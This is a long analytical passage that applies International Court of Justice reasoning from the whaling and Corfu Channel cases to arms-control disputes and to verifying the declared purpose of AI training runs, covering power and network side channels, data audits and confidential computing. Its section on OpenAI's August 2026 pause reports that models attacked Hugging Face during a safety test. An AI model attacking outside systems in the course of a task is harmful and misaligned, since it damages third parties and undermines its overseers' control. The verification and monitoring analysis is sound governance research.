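The distinction was central to the International Court of Justice's judgment in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). In the 1980s, the members of the 1946 whaling convention cut the catch limit for commercial whaling to zero. Article VIII of the convention still lets a government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". In the first season after the ban took effect for Japan, it began an Antarctic research programme, JARPA, which killed more than 6,700 minke whales over 18 years. A larger programme, JARPA II, followed in 2005. Australia sued in 2010, arguing that JARPA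 II was commercial whaling in disguise. The Court had jurisdiction because both countries had made general declarations accepting it.

The judges split the clause into two questions. They first asked whether JARPA II involved scientific research, and found that it broadly did, since scientists were systematically collecting and analysing data. They then asked whether the killing was "for purposes of" that research, which they tested by asking whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. Japan could therefore be doing real science and still lose if that science did not explain how many whales Japan planned to kill.

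Intention mattered little under this test. The judges observed that governments often pursue several goals with one policy. A research programme was not unlawful just because an official also wanted to keep whalers in work. But the research objectives alone had to justify the whole programme, so the wish to protect jobs could not justify killing more whales than the research needed.

In 2012 the head of Japan's Fisheries Agency told a parliamentary subcommittee that the Antarctic programme was necessary for "a stable supply of minke whale meat". The judges used this statement only to reject Japan's argument that its choice of species set the programme apart from commercial whaling, though a court looking for intention might have based its ruling on it.

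The International Court of Justice had reasoned in a similar way 65 years earlier, in *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949). In October 1946 Britain sent four warships through a strait beside Albania, partly to see whether Albanian guns would fire on British ships, as they had in May. Albania argued that this motive made the passage unlawful. The Court accepted that Britain had wanted to test Albania, but judged the passage by how the ships had sailed. They had sailed one behind another, not in the combat formation Albania had alleged.

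### What the judges examined in the whaling case

The judges found much of what they needed in Japan's own research plan, which set out what the scientists hoped to measure, how many whales of each species they would kill a year, and how long they would need to detect a change.

| Species | Planned catch per year | Period for detecting changes | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic minke whale | 850, plus or minus 10 per cent | 6 years | about 450 a year on average |
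| Fin whale | 50 | 12 years | 18 in the first seven seasons |
| Humpback whale | 50 | 12 years | none |

The judges first asked whether Japan needed to kill whales at all. They accepted that some of the data, such as stomach contents, could come only from dead animals. But Japan could produce no study of whether other methods, such as taking small tissue samples from living whales, could replace some of the killing.

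The judges next considered the scale of the killing. In its later seasons, JARPA had aimed for about 400 minke whales a year and no fin or humpback whales. Japan said JARPA II's higher targets served new objectives, mainly studying the Antarctic ecosystem and modelling how whale species compete for food. But the two programmes had much the same subjects and methods. Japan had also started JARPA II about a year before an international scientific committee finished reviewing JARPA's results, and caught 853 minke whales in the first season. The judges thought this haste supported Australia's claim that Japan's priority was to keep whaling without a break.

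The judges then looked at how Japan had arrived at its sample sizes, which depended heavily on choices that the plan mostly did not explain. Detecting a yearly fall of 1.5 per cent in the share of mature female minke whales that were pregnant, starting from 90 per cent, required 663 whales a year over six years but only 87 a year over twelve. Detecting a yearly fall of 2 per cent over six years required 348 a year. The judges did not object to any single choice, but they noticed that the choices consistently led to a total of about 850, as one would expect if Japan had picked the total beforehand.

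The sample sizes for the other species did not fit the objectives either. By the plan's own calculation, the scientists needed at least 131 fin whales and 131 humpbacks a year to detect a particular change in the age at which whales mature, but the plan allowed only 50 of each. Japan also planned to review the programme after six years, when the data on two of the three competing species would be only half complete.

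The gap between the target of 850 minke whales and the actual catch raised more doubts. Japan attributed the shortfall to sabotage by activists and a fire aboard its main ship, but the catch had already fallen to 505 and 551 in two seasons before the sabotage it described. Japan never revised its objectives or targets. It also argued that smaller catches could still produce useful science if the research took longer or accepted less precise results, which made it harder to explain why the target had to be 850.

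Three other features counted against Japan, though less heavily. The programme had no end date. It had killed about 3,600 whales and produced two peer-reviewed papers, which together used data from nine whales. It also cooperated little with other Antarctic research.

The Court held by twelve votes to four that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research, and it ordered Japan to revoke them. It also held, by thirteen votes to three, that Japan had met its duty to submit the research plan for review in advance. A state can therefore report an activity properly and still fail to show that the activity has its declared purpose.

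Judges Owada, Abraham, Bennouna and Yusuf dissented. Owada mainly argued that the convention left this decision largely to the government issuing the permits. In his view, the Court should have presumed that Japan was acting in good faith and required Australia to prove that the programme was unreasonable. The convention's wording gives him some support, since a government may attach whatever restrictions on numbers it "thinks fit". But if that phrase settled the matter, a government could authorise a catch of any size by calling it research. The majority answered that the purpose of the killing could not depend simply on the government's perception, which fits better with an agreement that otherwise prohibits such killing.

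### The test applied to Krasnoyarsk

If the two governments had taken the radar dispute to the Court at the end of 1987, the judges would have had the satellite photographs, the American calculations and the findings of the congressional visit, but not Katayev's note, the Soviet site plans or any admission.

In court, the United States would have had less to prove than its officials assumed. In the whaling case, the Court held that all whaling outside the research exception was prohibited, apart from traditional hunting by aboriginal peoples, so it saw no need to decide whether JARPA II was commercial. Agreed Statement F had the same structure. The Krasnoyarsk radar could be lawful only under its exceptions for tracking objects in space and for national technical means. If neither exception applied, the radar was illegal, and the judges would not have had to decide whether it was meant for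 early warning or battle management.

#### The stated objective

The Soviet Union claimed that the radar would track crewed spacecraft, but it published nothing like Japan's research plan to support that claim. The judges in the whaling case looked to Japan to explain the objective basis for its decision, so they would presumably have asked the Soviet Union which objects the radar would track, in which orbits, and why the existing radars were not enough.

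#### The site and direction

According to American calculations, a radar at this site facing north-east would have added nothing to the existing coverage of crewed flights. Similarly, the Court found that 50 fin whales were too few to show what the Japanese scientists wanted to know. In both cases the design could not serve the declared purpose. But the judges took the whale figures from Japan's own plan, while the radar figures came from the United States, the accuser, and Soviet experts would have challenged them.

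#### The tilt of the antennas

The antennas had a single low tilt, while the older Soviet satellite-tracking radars used four tilts. This is good evidence that the radar was not built only to track satellites. But the Court did not require a programme to use the best possible means of achieving its objectives, so a radar that tracked some satellites but lost them overhead might still pass the Court's test.

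#### The size and power

In the whaling case, the judges asked whether Japan's research needed 850 whales. A court hearing the Krasnoyarsk dispute could have asked whether satellite tracking needed so powerful a radar. A Soviet proposal in 1987 to limit the site's electricity implied that tracking required less than the planned supply. Japan weakened its own case in the same way when it said that smaller catches would do. But the Soviet proposal was unofficial, and international courts are reluctant to treat an offer of compromise as an admission.

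#### The record of use

The comparison is weakest here. In the whaling case, the judges could compare seven seasons of catches and publications with the plan. The radar had tracked nothing by 1987, and the visitors had found almost no equipment in it, so judges would have had to rely on its design alone.

#### The likely result

The Court would probably have ruled against the Soviet Union. If the American calculations held up under questioning, its finding on crewed spacecraft would have been fairly firm, because the radar's position and direction did not suit the job Moscow described. Its finding would have been less firm on satellite tracking in general, including the future satellites that some American analysts had in mind. A Soviet document from before 1983 that named those satellites and showed why they required this site could have changed the outcome. A general statement about future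 needs probably could not have, because the judges gave little weight to Japanese explanations without analysis.

The test also counters the argument that a dual-purpose radar was lawful because one purpose was tracking satellites. On the Court's reasoning, a second motive would not have disqualified the radar, but the Soviet Union would have had to justify the radar's site, direction, tilt and size by satellite tracking alone. It is hard to see how satellite tracking could have justified the direction.

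### Why the test helps less with the 9M729

Russia's main defence of the 9M729 was that it could not fly 500 km. That is a claim about physical fact, and the INF Treaty's rule on cruise missiles applied whatever Russia wanted the missile for. A court could not have settled the dispute by asking whether the design was reasonable in relation to a stated objective. A ground-launched missile suited in every way to defending a short stretch of border would still have been illegal if it could fly 501 km.

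The test could have helped in two smaller ways. If Russia had claimed the treaty's exemption for testing naval missiles on land, the judges could have asked whether the 9M729 was designed for ships, and its truck launcher and army designation would have counted against that. They could also have questioned Russia's claim that the new missile was longer than its predecessor, had the same fuel tank and flew 10 km less far. Such a design is possible, but a court would have wanted to see the engineering reasons for it. A poor explanation would have made a larger tank more likely, but somebody would still have had to measure the tank or prove the long flights to establish the range.

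A court could have been more useful on the legal questions the treaty left open, because judges routinely interpret vague terms. It could have ruled on which altitude and speed belonged to a missile's "standard design mode" and how different two missiles must be to count as separate types, but it would then have needed engineers to apply those rulings.

### Proof when the accused state holds the evidence

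A state that brings a claim normally has to prove the facts behind it. This is hard when the facts lie inside the other state's borders, as they did in the Corfu Channel case. Two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters on 22 October 1946, and 44 sailors died. Britain could not show who had laid the mines. It argued that two Yugoslav ships had laid them with Albania's agreement, or at least that Albania must have known about the minefield.

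The International Court of Justice rejected the charge of collusion. Britain's main witness, a former Yugoslav naval officer, said he had seen mines loaded onto two ships in a Yugoslav port, but he had not seen anybody lay them. The rest of his account repeated what other people had told him. The judges held that such a serious charge required more certainty than his evidence provided.

The court treated the question of Albania's knowledge differently. A state's control of its territory did not prove that it knew what happened there or shift the burden of proof. But that control often prevented the victim from obtaining direct evidence, so the victim could rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence. The inferences had to "leave no room for reasonable doubt", and carried special weight when several linked facts led to one conclusion.

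The judges relied on two sets of facts. Albania had been watching the strait closely, and even after it knew of the minefield, it protested about British ships but not about the mines. The minelayers would also have been easy to see. Court-appointed naval experts estimated that they had spent at least two hours in the area, passing within about 500 metres of the shore. In the experts' test at the site on a moonless night, observers at a lookout post heard a small, blacked-out motor ship from 1,800 metres away and saw it clearly. The Court concluded that Albania must have known about the minelaying and was responsible for the explosions.

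An editorial comment from the time, *Corfu Channel Case*, observed that this freer use of inference in practice shifted the burden of proof. That seems right, although the Court denied shifting it. Once Britain had proved that Albania was watching the strait, Albania needed a convincing account of how it had missed the minelayers.

The whaling judgment went somewhat further, concluding that the evidence did "not establish" that Japan's programme was reasonable, so gaps in the evidence counted against Japan. The dissenters' complaint is most persuasive on this point. The majority's approach is still defensible for a purpose exception, because the state that claims the exception made the plan and should be able to explain it.

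The choice between these approaches could have decided the Krasnoyarsk case. The British view that the Soviet explanation was "plausible" would have been a serious obstacle if the United States had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the radar was for early warning, but would have mattered much less if the Soviet Union had to show why the radar's design suited satellite tracking. The Court would probably have demanded stronger proof for the graver charge that the radar was part of a nationwide missile defence.

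The Corfu Channel rules would have only partly helped the United States in the 9M729 dispute. The Court held that a state may have to explain an unlawful act on its territory and cannot simply plead ignorance. That principle would have weakened Russia's claim, in the early years, that it did not know which missile the Americans meant. But an inference has to rest on proven facts. In Corfu Channel, the Court had a chart of the minefield, witnesses, and Albania's own diplomatic notes. In public, the United States offered Coats's description of the flights, which no outsider could check. That evidence is closer to the second-hand parts of the Yugoslav officer's account.

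### Documents that a state keeps secret

Both sides in the 9M729 dispute withheld evidence for security reasons. Russia did not release the missile's design files, and the United States did not release the flight data. The Court faced a similar problem in the Corfu Channel case, when it asked Britain for the naval orders behind the October passage and Britain refused on grounds of naval secrecy. The Court's Statute allows it to ask for documents and formally note a refusal, but it cannot force a government to hand them over. The judges noted Britain's refusal and declined to draw any conclusion from it that differed from what the actual events showed.

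A refusal to disclose evidence is therefore not an admission, and Russia could have kept its drawings secret without losing the case for that reason alone. The judges did count Albania's silence about the mines against it, but they had other facts that supported the same conclusion.

The rule is harsher for an accuser, which needs its evidence to win. If the United States had withheld its flight data, the judges would have had little reason to accept its account of the long flights. A closed hearing would have kept the data from the public but not from Russia, since each side normally sees what the other gives the Court. Coats worried that Russia would learn how the Americans had detected the tests. The United States might have had to choose between winning the case and protecting its sources.

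Independent experts could have reduced the problem by measuring missiles directly, as the naval experts had tested visibility from the Albanian coast. This would have required Russia's cooperation and a way to stop it from choosing which missiles the experts saw.

### Whether judges would defer to states or experts

One objection is that judges, who are not engineers, would simply accept what a government or its experts told them about a technical matter. Japan sought nearly this much deference for most of the whaling case. It argued that the International Court of Justice could not properly assess scientific policy, and should step in only if a decision was arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or in bad faith. Near the end of the hearings, Japan accepted that its decision had to be objectively reasonable and supported by coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence.

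The objection is partly right. The judges did not decide whether the whales' ear plugs gave reliable ages or whether it was worth examining more stomach contents. The experts disagreed on both questions, and the judges treated them as matters of scientific opinion. They also declined to say which research period was scientifically better.

The judges could still rule against Japan without settling those disputes. They checked whether Japan's reasons were consistent with its own figures, and relied on points that its own expert conceded. That expert, Lars Walløe, testified that Japanese scientists had not always explained their sample sizes clearly. He called the six-year period "arbitrary" and thought the plan for fin whales was "not very well conceived". When one of Australia's experts said that a smaller catch of minke whales would give nearly the same accuracy, Japan did not refute him.

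The International Court of Justice made such concessions more likely by having each side submit its experts' statements more than two months before the hearings and letting the other side answer them in writing. But none of the Japanese scientists who had designed the programme testified, so nobody could ask them why they had chosen 850.

Judges can also rely too heavily on experts they appoint themselves. In the Corfu Channel case, the court gave great weight to the opinion of the naval officers it had appointed, but did not accept all of it. It found their first report inconclusive and sent them to Albania to check it. It also disregarded one lookout post that the officers had assumed was there, because nobody had proved it existed.

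Judges might well be more cautious about a military radar than about whales, especially if a government said that an explanation would reveal its defences. But the wording of the ABM Treaty would have given them less reason to defer than the whaling convention did. The convention let a government set the conditions of its permits as it thought fit, yet the Court still reviewed Japan's decision. Agreed Statement F gave neither government that kind of discretion over what counted as a radar for tracking objects in space.

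## What a training run reveals about its purpose

A court applying the reasoning of the whaling judgment to a training run would ask whether the run's size and design suited its declared purpose. An inspector would need extensive access to the developer's business to collect some of the facts required to answer that. The table below lists these facts, from what an inspector could observe outside the site to who receives the finished model. Its entries are inferences from how training works, because no inspector is known to have checked a training run under a treaty.

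| Observable | Access needed | What it shows about size | What it shows about use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site power and chip count | Satellite images, an electricity meter, a walk through the halls | The most that the site could compute | Almost nothing |
| Duration | A record of power use over months | With the chip count, a ceiling on total FLOP | Almost nothing |
| Total FLOP | Chip count, duration and the share of the chips' speed in use, or the developer's code | The size itself | Whether the size is plausible for the declared use |
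| Network traffic | Counters or taps on the cables between servers | How many chips work on one run | Whether the chips are training a model, but not on what subject |
| Model architecture | The developer's code | The number of weights | What kinds of input the model can read |
| Training data | The files, or a random sample of them | The amount of data | Which subjects the model can learn |
| Training objective and reward tasks | The code and the list of tasks | Little | What the developer is teaching the model to do |
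| Tests during training | The developer's test records | Little | Which abilities the developer cares about |
| Finished model's abilities | Permission to run the model | A rough indication | What the model can do, declared or not |
| Recipients | Contracts, access records, the location of the weights | Little | The actual use, but only after training |

The upper rows mostly concern size, and the lower rows mostly concern use. Evidence of use is harder to obtain because it comes from the data, code and weights, which are also the developer's most valuable secrets.

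### Power, chips and time

A large site is hard to miss. At up to 700 W each, 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips can draw 35 MW, and cooling and other equipment add to that. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think satellite images could reveal a data centre under construction but probably not whether it was for AI. They would rely on inspectors to count the chips and check their identity numbers, and on cameras to confirm that the chips stay where they are.

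To work out total FLOP from the chips and the running time, an inspector also needs the share of the chips' speed that the developer uses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), says this share can be anything from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent, and that about 50 per cent is common in training. An inspector who knew only the chips and the dates might therefore overestimate an efficient run by a factor of two. That error would matter for a run close to a cap, but not for one a hundred times above it.

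A run's size is evidence about its use only when it is out of proportion to the declared purpose. Baker and colleagues suggest a "sanity check" for such mismatches. If a major AI company claimed to be spending $1 billion of computing on weather simulations, for example, inspectors could reasonably be suspicious. They would then have a reason to ask for more evidence, but the mismatch would not show what the company was really doing.

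### What the chips' power and traffic show

The chips in a training run work in step. Each group calculates corrections to the model's weights from its own share of the data. The groups then exchange corrections, update the weights and start again. This cycle causes regular bursts of network traffic and regular changes in power draw. Inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, does not update the weights.

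In 2026 several researchers tested whether an outsider could recognise training from these signals. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip in 930 five-second traces, covering 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their method distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models they had not used to build it. The weight update was particularly easy to recognise.

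Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested an idea that Scher and Thiergart had described. An inspector records a chip's current while it does the declared work, and later looks for current that differs from the recording. Kimpson used recordings of inference and idling on one H200. The method flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained training, and it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But the recording has to cover everything the owner has declared. When Kimpson left out the idle periods, the alarm was on nearly the whole time the chip was idle.

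Other studies use measurements taken closer to the chips or further away. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses readings from the chips themselves, with a dataset of 93 training workloads, 40 inference workloads and 19 that are not machine learning. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for training in the power use of a whole site, which would require the least access of all. With a meter that took at least two readings a second, their method found at least 96 per cent of training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, as long as the operator did not try to hide them. They tested it on simulated data, so its accuracy at a real site is unknown.

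These researchers asked only whether chips were training a model. The same signals would probably be a poor guide to the model's purpose. The arithmetic in a training step depends mainly on the model's size and structure, so if a developer trained two models of the same design, one on proteins and one on English, the chips would probably draw much the same current. Baker and colleagues likewise call this kind of classification "too coarse-grained" to check rules that prohibit specific types of development.

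*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that even the line between training and inference may stop being reliable as developers get more out of computation after training and the two kinds of work grow more alike.

Inspectors can learn more about a run's size from network traffic than from power use, because traffic shows which chips are working together. Scher and Thiergart propose limiting this traffic to prevent large runs. Inspectors would divide a site into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. The slow connections could carry text answers to users, but not the corrections that chips have to exchange in a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code.

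A tap that read the contents of traffic between servers could in principle reveal what the chips were computing. Baker and colleagues put the rate of these connections at about 100 gigabytes a second. At that rate, one tap would fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds, so inspectors could keep only samples. Nobody yet knows how to use such samples to confirm that the machines ran only the declared program.

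### The architecture and the data

A model's architecture is the arrangement of its layers and weights. An inspector could determine the exact number of weights from it, but would learn less about the model's use, because developers build models of text, proteins and weather from the same general design, called a transformer.

The part of the architecture that receives the input reveals more. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a model can represent the 20 standard ones with little more than 20 symbols. A language model typically has a vocabulary of tens of thousands of text fragments or more. If inspectors found such a vocabulary in a supposed protein model, they would have good reason to doubt that it read only proteins. A small vocabulary would be weaker evidence for the declaration, because some language models read text one character at a time.

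The training data are the best guide to what a model could learn before anyone has trained it. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to audit them:

- calculate statistics, such as how often each symbol appears, and compare them with what the declared type of data should look like;
- trace a random sample to its origin, such as a public database;
- measure how well an existing model predicts the data, which shows how similar they are to the data that the existing model learned from;
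- have an AI model read the data and report anything unexpected.

A computer could do all of this without anyone reading the files. It should be easy to tell DNA from English, since DNA has four letters and no words. Distinguishing medical research from weapons research would be much harder, because the same papers and sequences can serve both. Baker and colleagues regard data audits as a supplement to other checks, each with its own weaknesses.

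### Why broad text produces a general-purpose model

In pre-training, a language model needs many different abilities to predict text well. Working out what a computer program does helps the model predict the next line of code, and knowing some chemistry helps it predict the next step in a chemistry textbook. The same weights have to make all these predictions, so training strengthens whatever abilities help with any part of the data.

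This calculation does not use the declared purpose. If a state declared a run to be for medicine and pre-trained the model on a vast collection of websites, books and code, the model could also write software and summarise legal judgments. The developer could use post-training to make it better at medicine and have it refuse other questions, but most of its other abilities would probably remain in the weights.

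A model trained only on proteins is narrower. It can learn which amino acids tend to occur together and how that relates to a protein's shape and function, but it cannot answer a question in English or write a program because its data contain no English or code. A weather model is similarly narrow. It typically takes in temperatures, winds and pressures across a grid of points and predicts the same quantities for a later time.

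Narrow models can still have more than one use. Some medicines and some poisons are proteins, and both farmers and air forces need weather forecasts. Training data could therefore support a declaration that a model is for biology far better than a declaration that it is for medicine and not for weapons, because the second depends on how people use the model as well as on its subject.

### Tasks, tests, abilities and recipients

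In pre-training, the objective reveals little by itself, since predicting what comes next works for both DNA and English. Reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, reveals more. The developer sets the model tasks, scores its attempts and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Somebody has to write or buy each task and a way to score it, so the list of tasks is close to a record of what the developer wants the model to do. Thousands of tasks in repairing commercial software would be hard to reconcile with a declared biology model, but a few programming tasks would be consistent with one, because biologists write programs to analyse their data.

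Developers also save copies of a model during training and test them, because a developer spending hundreds of millions of dollars will want to know whether the model is improving at its intended job. If inspectors could confirm that the test records were authentic, records full of biology tests would support a declaration that the model was for biology, and records with none would cast serious doubt on it.

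Inspectors could also test the finished model. If a declared biology model proved good at finding flaws in software, they would have direct evidence of an undeclared ability. A poor result would be less informative, because the model might do better with different instructions or a little more training. Scher and Thiergart describe the science of such tests as still in its early stages. Inspectors who wanted earlier notice would have to test copies of the model saved during the run.

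The best evidence of how a model is actually used is who receives it. A model that goes to hospitals and university laboratories probably serves a different purpose from one that goes only to an army. Baker and colleagues point out that examining a developer's public products would not reveal uses that are not public. A list of recipients may also go out of date quickly, because anyone who has the weights can copy them. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre and monitoring that site closely, which would make later use easier to track.

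### What inspectors could verify, how confidentially and how soon

No government is likely to hand a rival its weights and code, so both reports discuss ways to test these files without showing them to the other side. In one arrangement that Baker and colleagues describe, the inspecting state supplies and guards a small group of computers, while the inspected state controls what leaves the building. The computers run tests on the files that both sides have agreed on, and only a short answer such as "pass" or "fail" comes out.

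Another option is Confidential Computing, which is meant to let a chip run an approved program on secret files without exposing them. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Baker and colleagues doubt that today's chips would withstand a determined government. They cite Intel's report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of this technology during 2024. If the flaws were in the hardware, the only fix might be to replace the chips, which would cost $120 billion for four million H100s at $30,000 each.

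With these and other methods, Baker and colleagues think states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Three are technical and use the chips' own security features, network taps, and sensors that measure things like power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and intelligence agencies. The researchers based their findings on published work and 18 expert interviews, and their paper had not been formally peer reviewed.

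Their claim covers rules that refer to measurable properties of models, data and code, and a declared purpose is not such a property. For example, they suggest that a restriction on large models specialised for military purposes might be written as a limit on training with weapons data. Inspectors would then check the data, but somebody would still have to decide whether the limit achieved its aim. Baker and colleagues leave that as an open problem. Scher and Thiergart also rely on a measurable proxy. They use the size of pre-training to stand in for danger, and they expect it to become a worse proxy over time.

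The layers that rely on people might be better at establishing intention. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. Many people on a project of that size would know what the model was for, as Katayev knew about the Krasnoyarsk radar. Baker and colleagues propose regular private meetings between inspectors and staff, so that attending one would not identify anyone as a whistleblower. They admit that the method depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Developers may also need fewer people as AI takes over more of the work.

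Whistleblower programmes and interviews could be in place soonest, because they need little new technology. The technical layers would need substantial research before they could resist a state that wanted to defeat them. Scher and Thiergart roughly estimate that a chip registry and physical inspections could each be ready in less than a year, and continuous monitoring of what enters and leaves a data centre in less than two. Chips that report their own location would take two to four years. A tamper-proof box holding a chip and a small monitoring computer might take less than two years to design and test, and building the same protection into new chips perhaps three to five.

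The quickest items on that list all show how many chips there are and where they are. Inspectors could therefore probably establish the size of a run years before they could examine its data or code without exposing them. A government could shorten the wait by giving inspectors more access, which Scher and Thiergart say can often replace technology, but this would put its secrets at greater risk.

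### A declared biology model of 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Suppose a state announces that it will train a biology model on 50,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the developer expects to use 40 per cent of that speed. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the total is:

50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is about 160 times the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in the MIRI proposal and about 40 times the estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a general-purpose model. The run would take 108 million chip-hours, which would cost about $216 million at $2 per chip-hour, a price Baker and colleagues use in one of their estimates.

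Published biology models are much smaller. One of the largest is Evo 2, a model of DNA that the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released with its partners in 2025. It has 40 billion weights and learned from about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. The rule of thumb for language models should give a reasonable estimate of its size:

6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The declared run would be about 70 times as large. Somebody may have published a larger biology model by late 2026, which would narrow the gap. The developer may want to go well beyond the previous model, so a gap of this size does not show that the declaration is false. But the state should be able to explain what the extra computation is for.

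An inspector should next ask how many weights the model has and how many letters or fragments it is trained on. By the same rule of thumb, the two numbers multiplied together must come to about 2.6 × 10²⁵, so the state has to declare a very large model, a very large amount of data, or both.

| Weights | Data needed |
|---|---|
| 40 billion, as in Evo 2 | 650 trillion letters |
| 1 trillion | 26 trillion letters |
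| 2.8 trillion | 9.3 trillion letters, as in Evo 2 |

If the state chose the first row, inspectors could ask where it had found 70 times as much data as Evo 2 used, or why it expected repeated passes through the same data to help. If it chose the last row, they could ask for evidence that such a large model would learn more from that amount of DNA than a smaller one would. Developers usually train a series of small models before paying for a big one. If the larger models in that series were better at predicting the effects of mutations, the declaration would be much more convincing. It would be strange for a developer to spend $216 million without running such trials.

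Other facts could support the declaration. A random sample of the data might consist almost entirely of DNA and protein sequences and laboratory measurements. The developer might employ biologists who could explain the design, and it might have agreements with laboratories to test the model's predictions. Its test records from the first week onward might be about biology.

The declaration would look doubtful if a large share of the data were ordinary web pages and code, if the reward tasks came from office work or software engineering, if the developer mostly tested the model on mathematics and programming, or if the only recipient were a company that sold a general assistant.

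The hardest case would be a biology model that really needed text, perhaps because the developer wanted it to read research papers and discuss experiments with scientists. To read English well, it would probably need so much general text that it would become a general-purpose model, even though its declared purpose was true. Under the reasonableness test, inspectors could ask whether biology explained the amount and kind of text. They might accept millions of research papers and question a collection of court judgments. But if broad text made the model better at reading the papers, the developer could reasonably justify including the judgments too.

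Baker and colleagues expect their methods to work for a rule that covers 90 per cent of a large model's training data, but not necessarily for one that covers all of it. A tenth of this run would be 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 16 times MIRI's cap. An inspector could therefore correctly report that nine-tenths of the run was biology even if the remaining tenth was enough to train a substantial general-purpose model.

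### OpenAI's pause of August 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI paused a kind of training that it defined partly by purpose. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported the pause on 18 August. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models "intended for deployment" (release to users) while it secured its research systems and expanded its monitoring.

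OpenAI gave two reasons for pausing frontier reinforcement learning. Its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test, and there were early signs that Astra, a model under development, might have reached the level of hacking ability that OpenAI calls critical. The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* quotes the chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the whole industry would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime".

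OpenAI continued smaller training runs and tests, and some work on Astra already met the new security standards. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold after the two weeks.

The pause was a company's own decision rather than a state's treaty declaration, but it would have been difficult to verify for the same reason. Reinforcement learning on a future product can use the same chips, code and tasks as reinforcement learning for research, and the difference lies in the company's plan for the model.

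Someone watching the power supply of OpenAI's data centres probably could not have confirmed the pause, because other work could have used the chips it freed. Sensors on the chips might not have confirmed it either. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers between updates to its weights, so their readings would probably look like a mixture of training and inference.

Inspectors with records of every update to the weights could have checked that reinforcement learning on particular models stopped on one date and resumed on another. OpenAI would first have had to tell them which models it intended to deploy, and they would have needed its release plans or interviews with its staff to find out whether that list was complete. Later releases would have been a weak check, since a company can turn a research model into a product months later without having lied about its original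 plans.

The hold on the largest planned run would have been somewhat easier to check, because a very large run occupies many chips for a long time. But OpenAI's sentence announcing the hold, as Help Net Security quotes it, gives no figure for the run's size, so inspectors would have had to ask how large a run could be before it counted as the one on hold.

Online commenters raised similar doubts at the time. *"Slamming on the brakes", OpenAI delays frontier model training for two weeks* (Liu, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, describes comments that OpenAI's security work was close to a black box to outsiders. Some commenters suspected that the training run was going badly and that safety was a convenient explanation for the delay. They offered little evidence, but Liu notes that outsiders would find it hard to tell a safety delay from a troubled run. OpenAI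 said it would publish a technical report on what it had learned.

OpenAI was already collecting some of the information an inspector would want. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's monitoring system examines every fragment of text a model generates in the work it covers, and that the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a possible problem. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing cost of the inference it covers. The alerts go to OpenAI's teams, so an outsider would need the company's permission to see them.

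## Where the comparison with training runs holds and where it fails

Researchers often look to nuclear history for lessons about AI, and Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that do so. Critics usually object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, reports that some see the nuclear analogy as a distraction from what is new about AI. Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it can show that a method that worked for missiles would not work for AI.

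The comparison between the two disputes and a training run depends on five premises:

1. The two sides disagreed about how to classify an object, not about whether it existed.
2. A design that suits two uses cannot by itself show which one its owner intends.
3. Observation from outside was enough to raise the charge.
4. The accuser had time to respond before the object could do much harm.
5. Two acts that look lawful separately can together amount to something prohibited.

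If all five held for both disputes and for training runs, a government could expect a dispute over a run's declared purpose to go much like the two earlier ones. The claims about AI below are inferences, except those attributed to a named author.

### 1. A dispute about classification

From 1983 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that there was a large radar at Krasnoyarsk but disagreed about what it was for. With the 9M729, Russia claimed for about four years not to know which missile the United States meant. The two governments began arguing about how to classify the missile only after Russia acknowledged it in late 2017.

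A state that wants an exemption has to announce its run, so a dispute over a declared run would start where the Krasnoyarsk dispute did. But a government that wanted to cheat might not declare the run at all. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives some support for this worry. It found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a declared site under the standard safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret facilities instead, and the standard safeguards did not detect them. Iraq ran its secret programme in buildings next to the declared ones.

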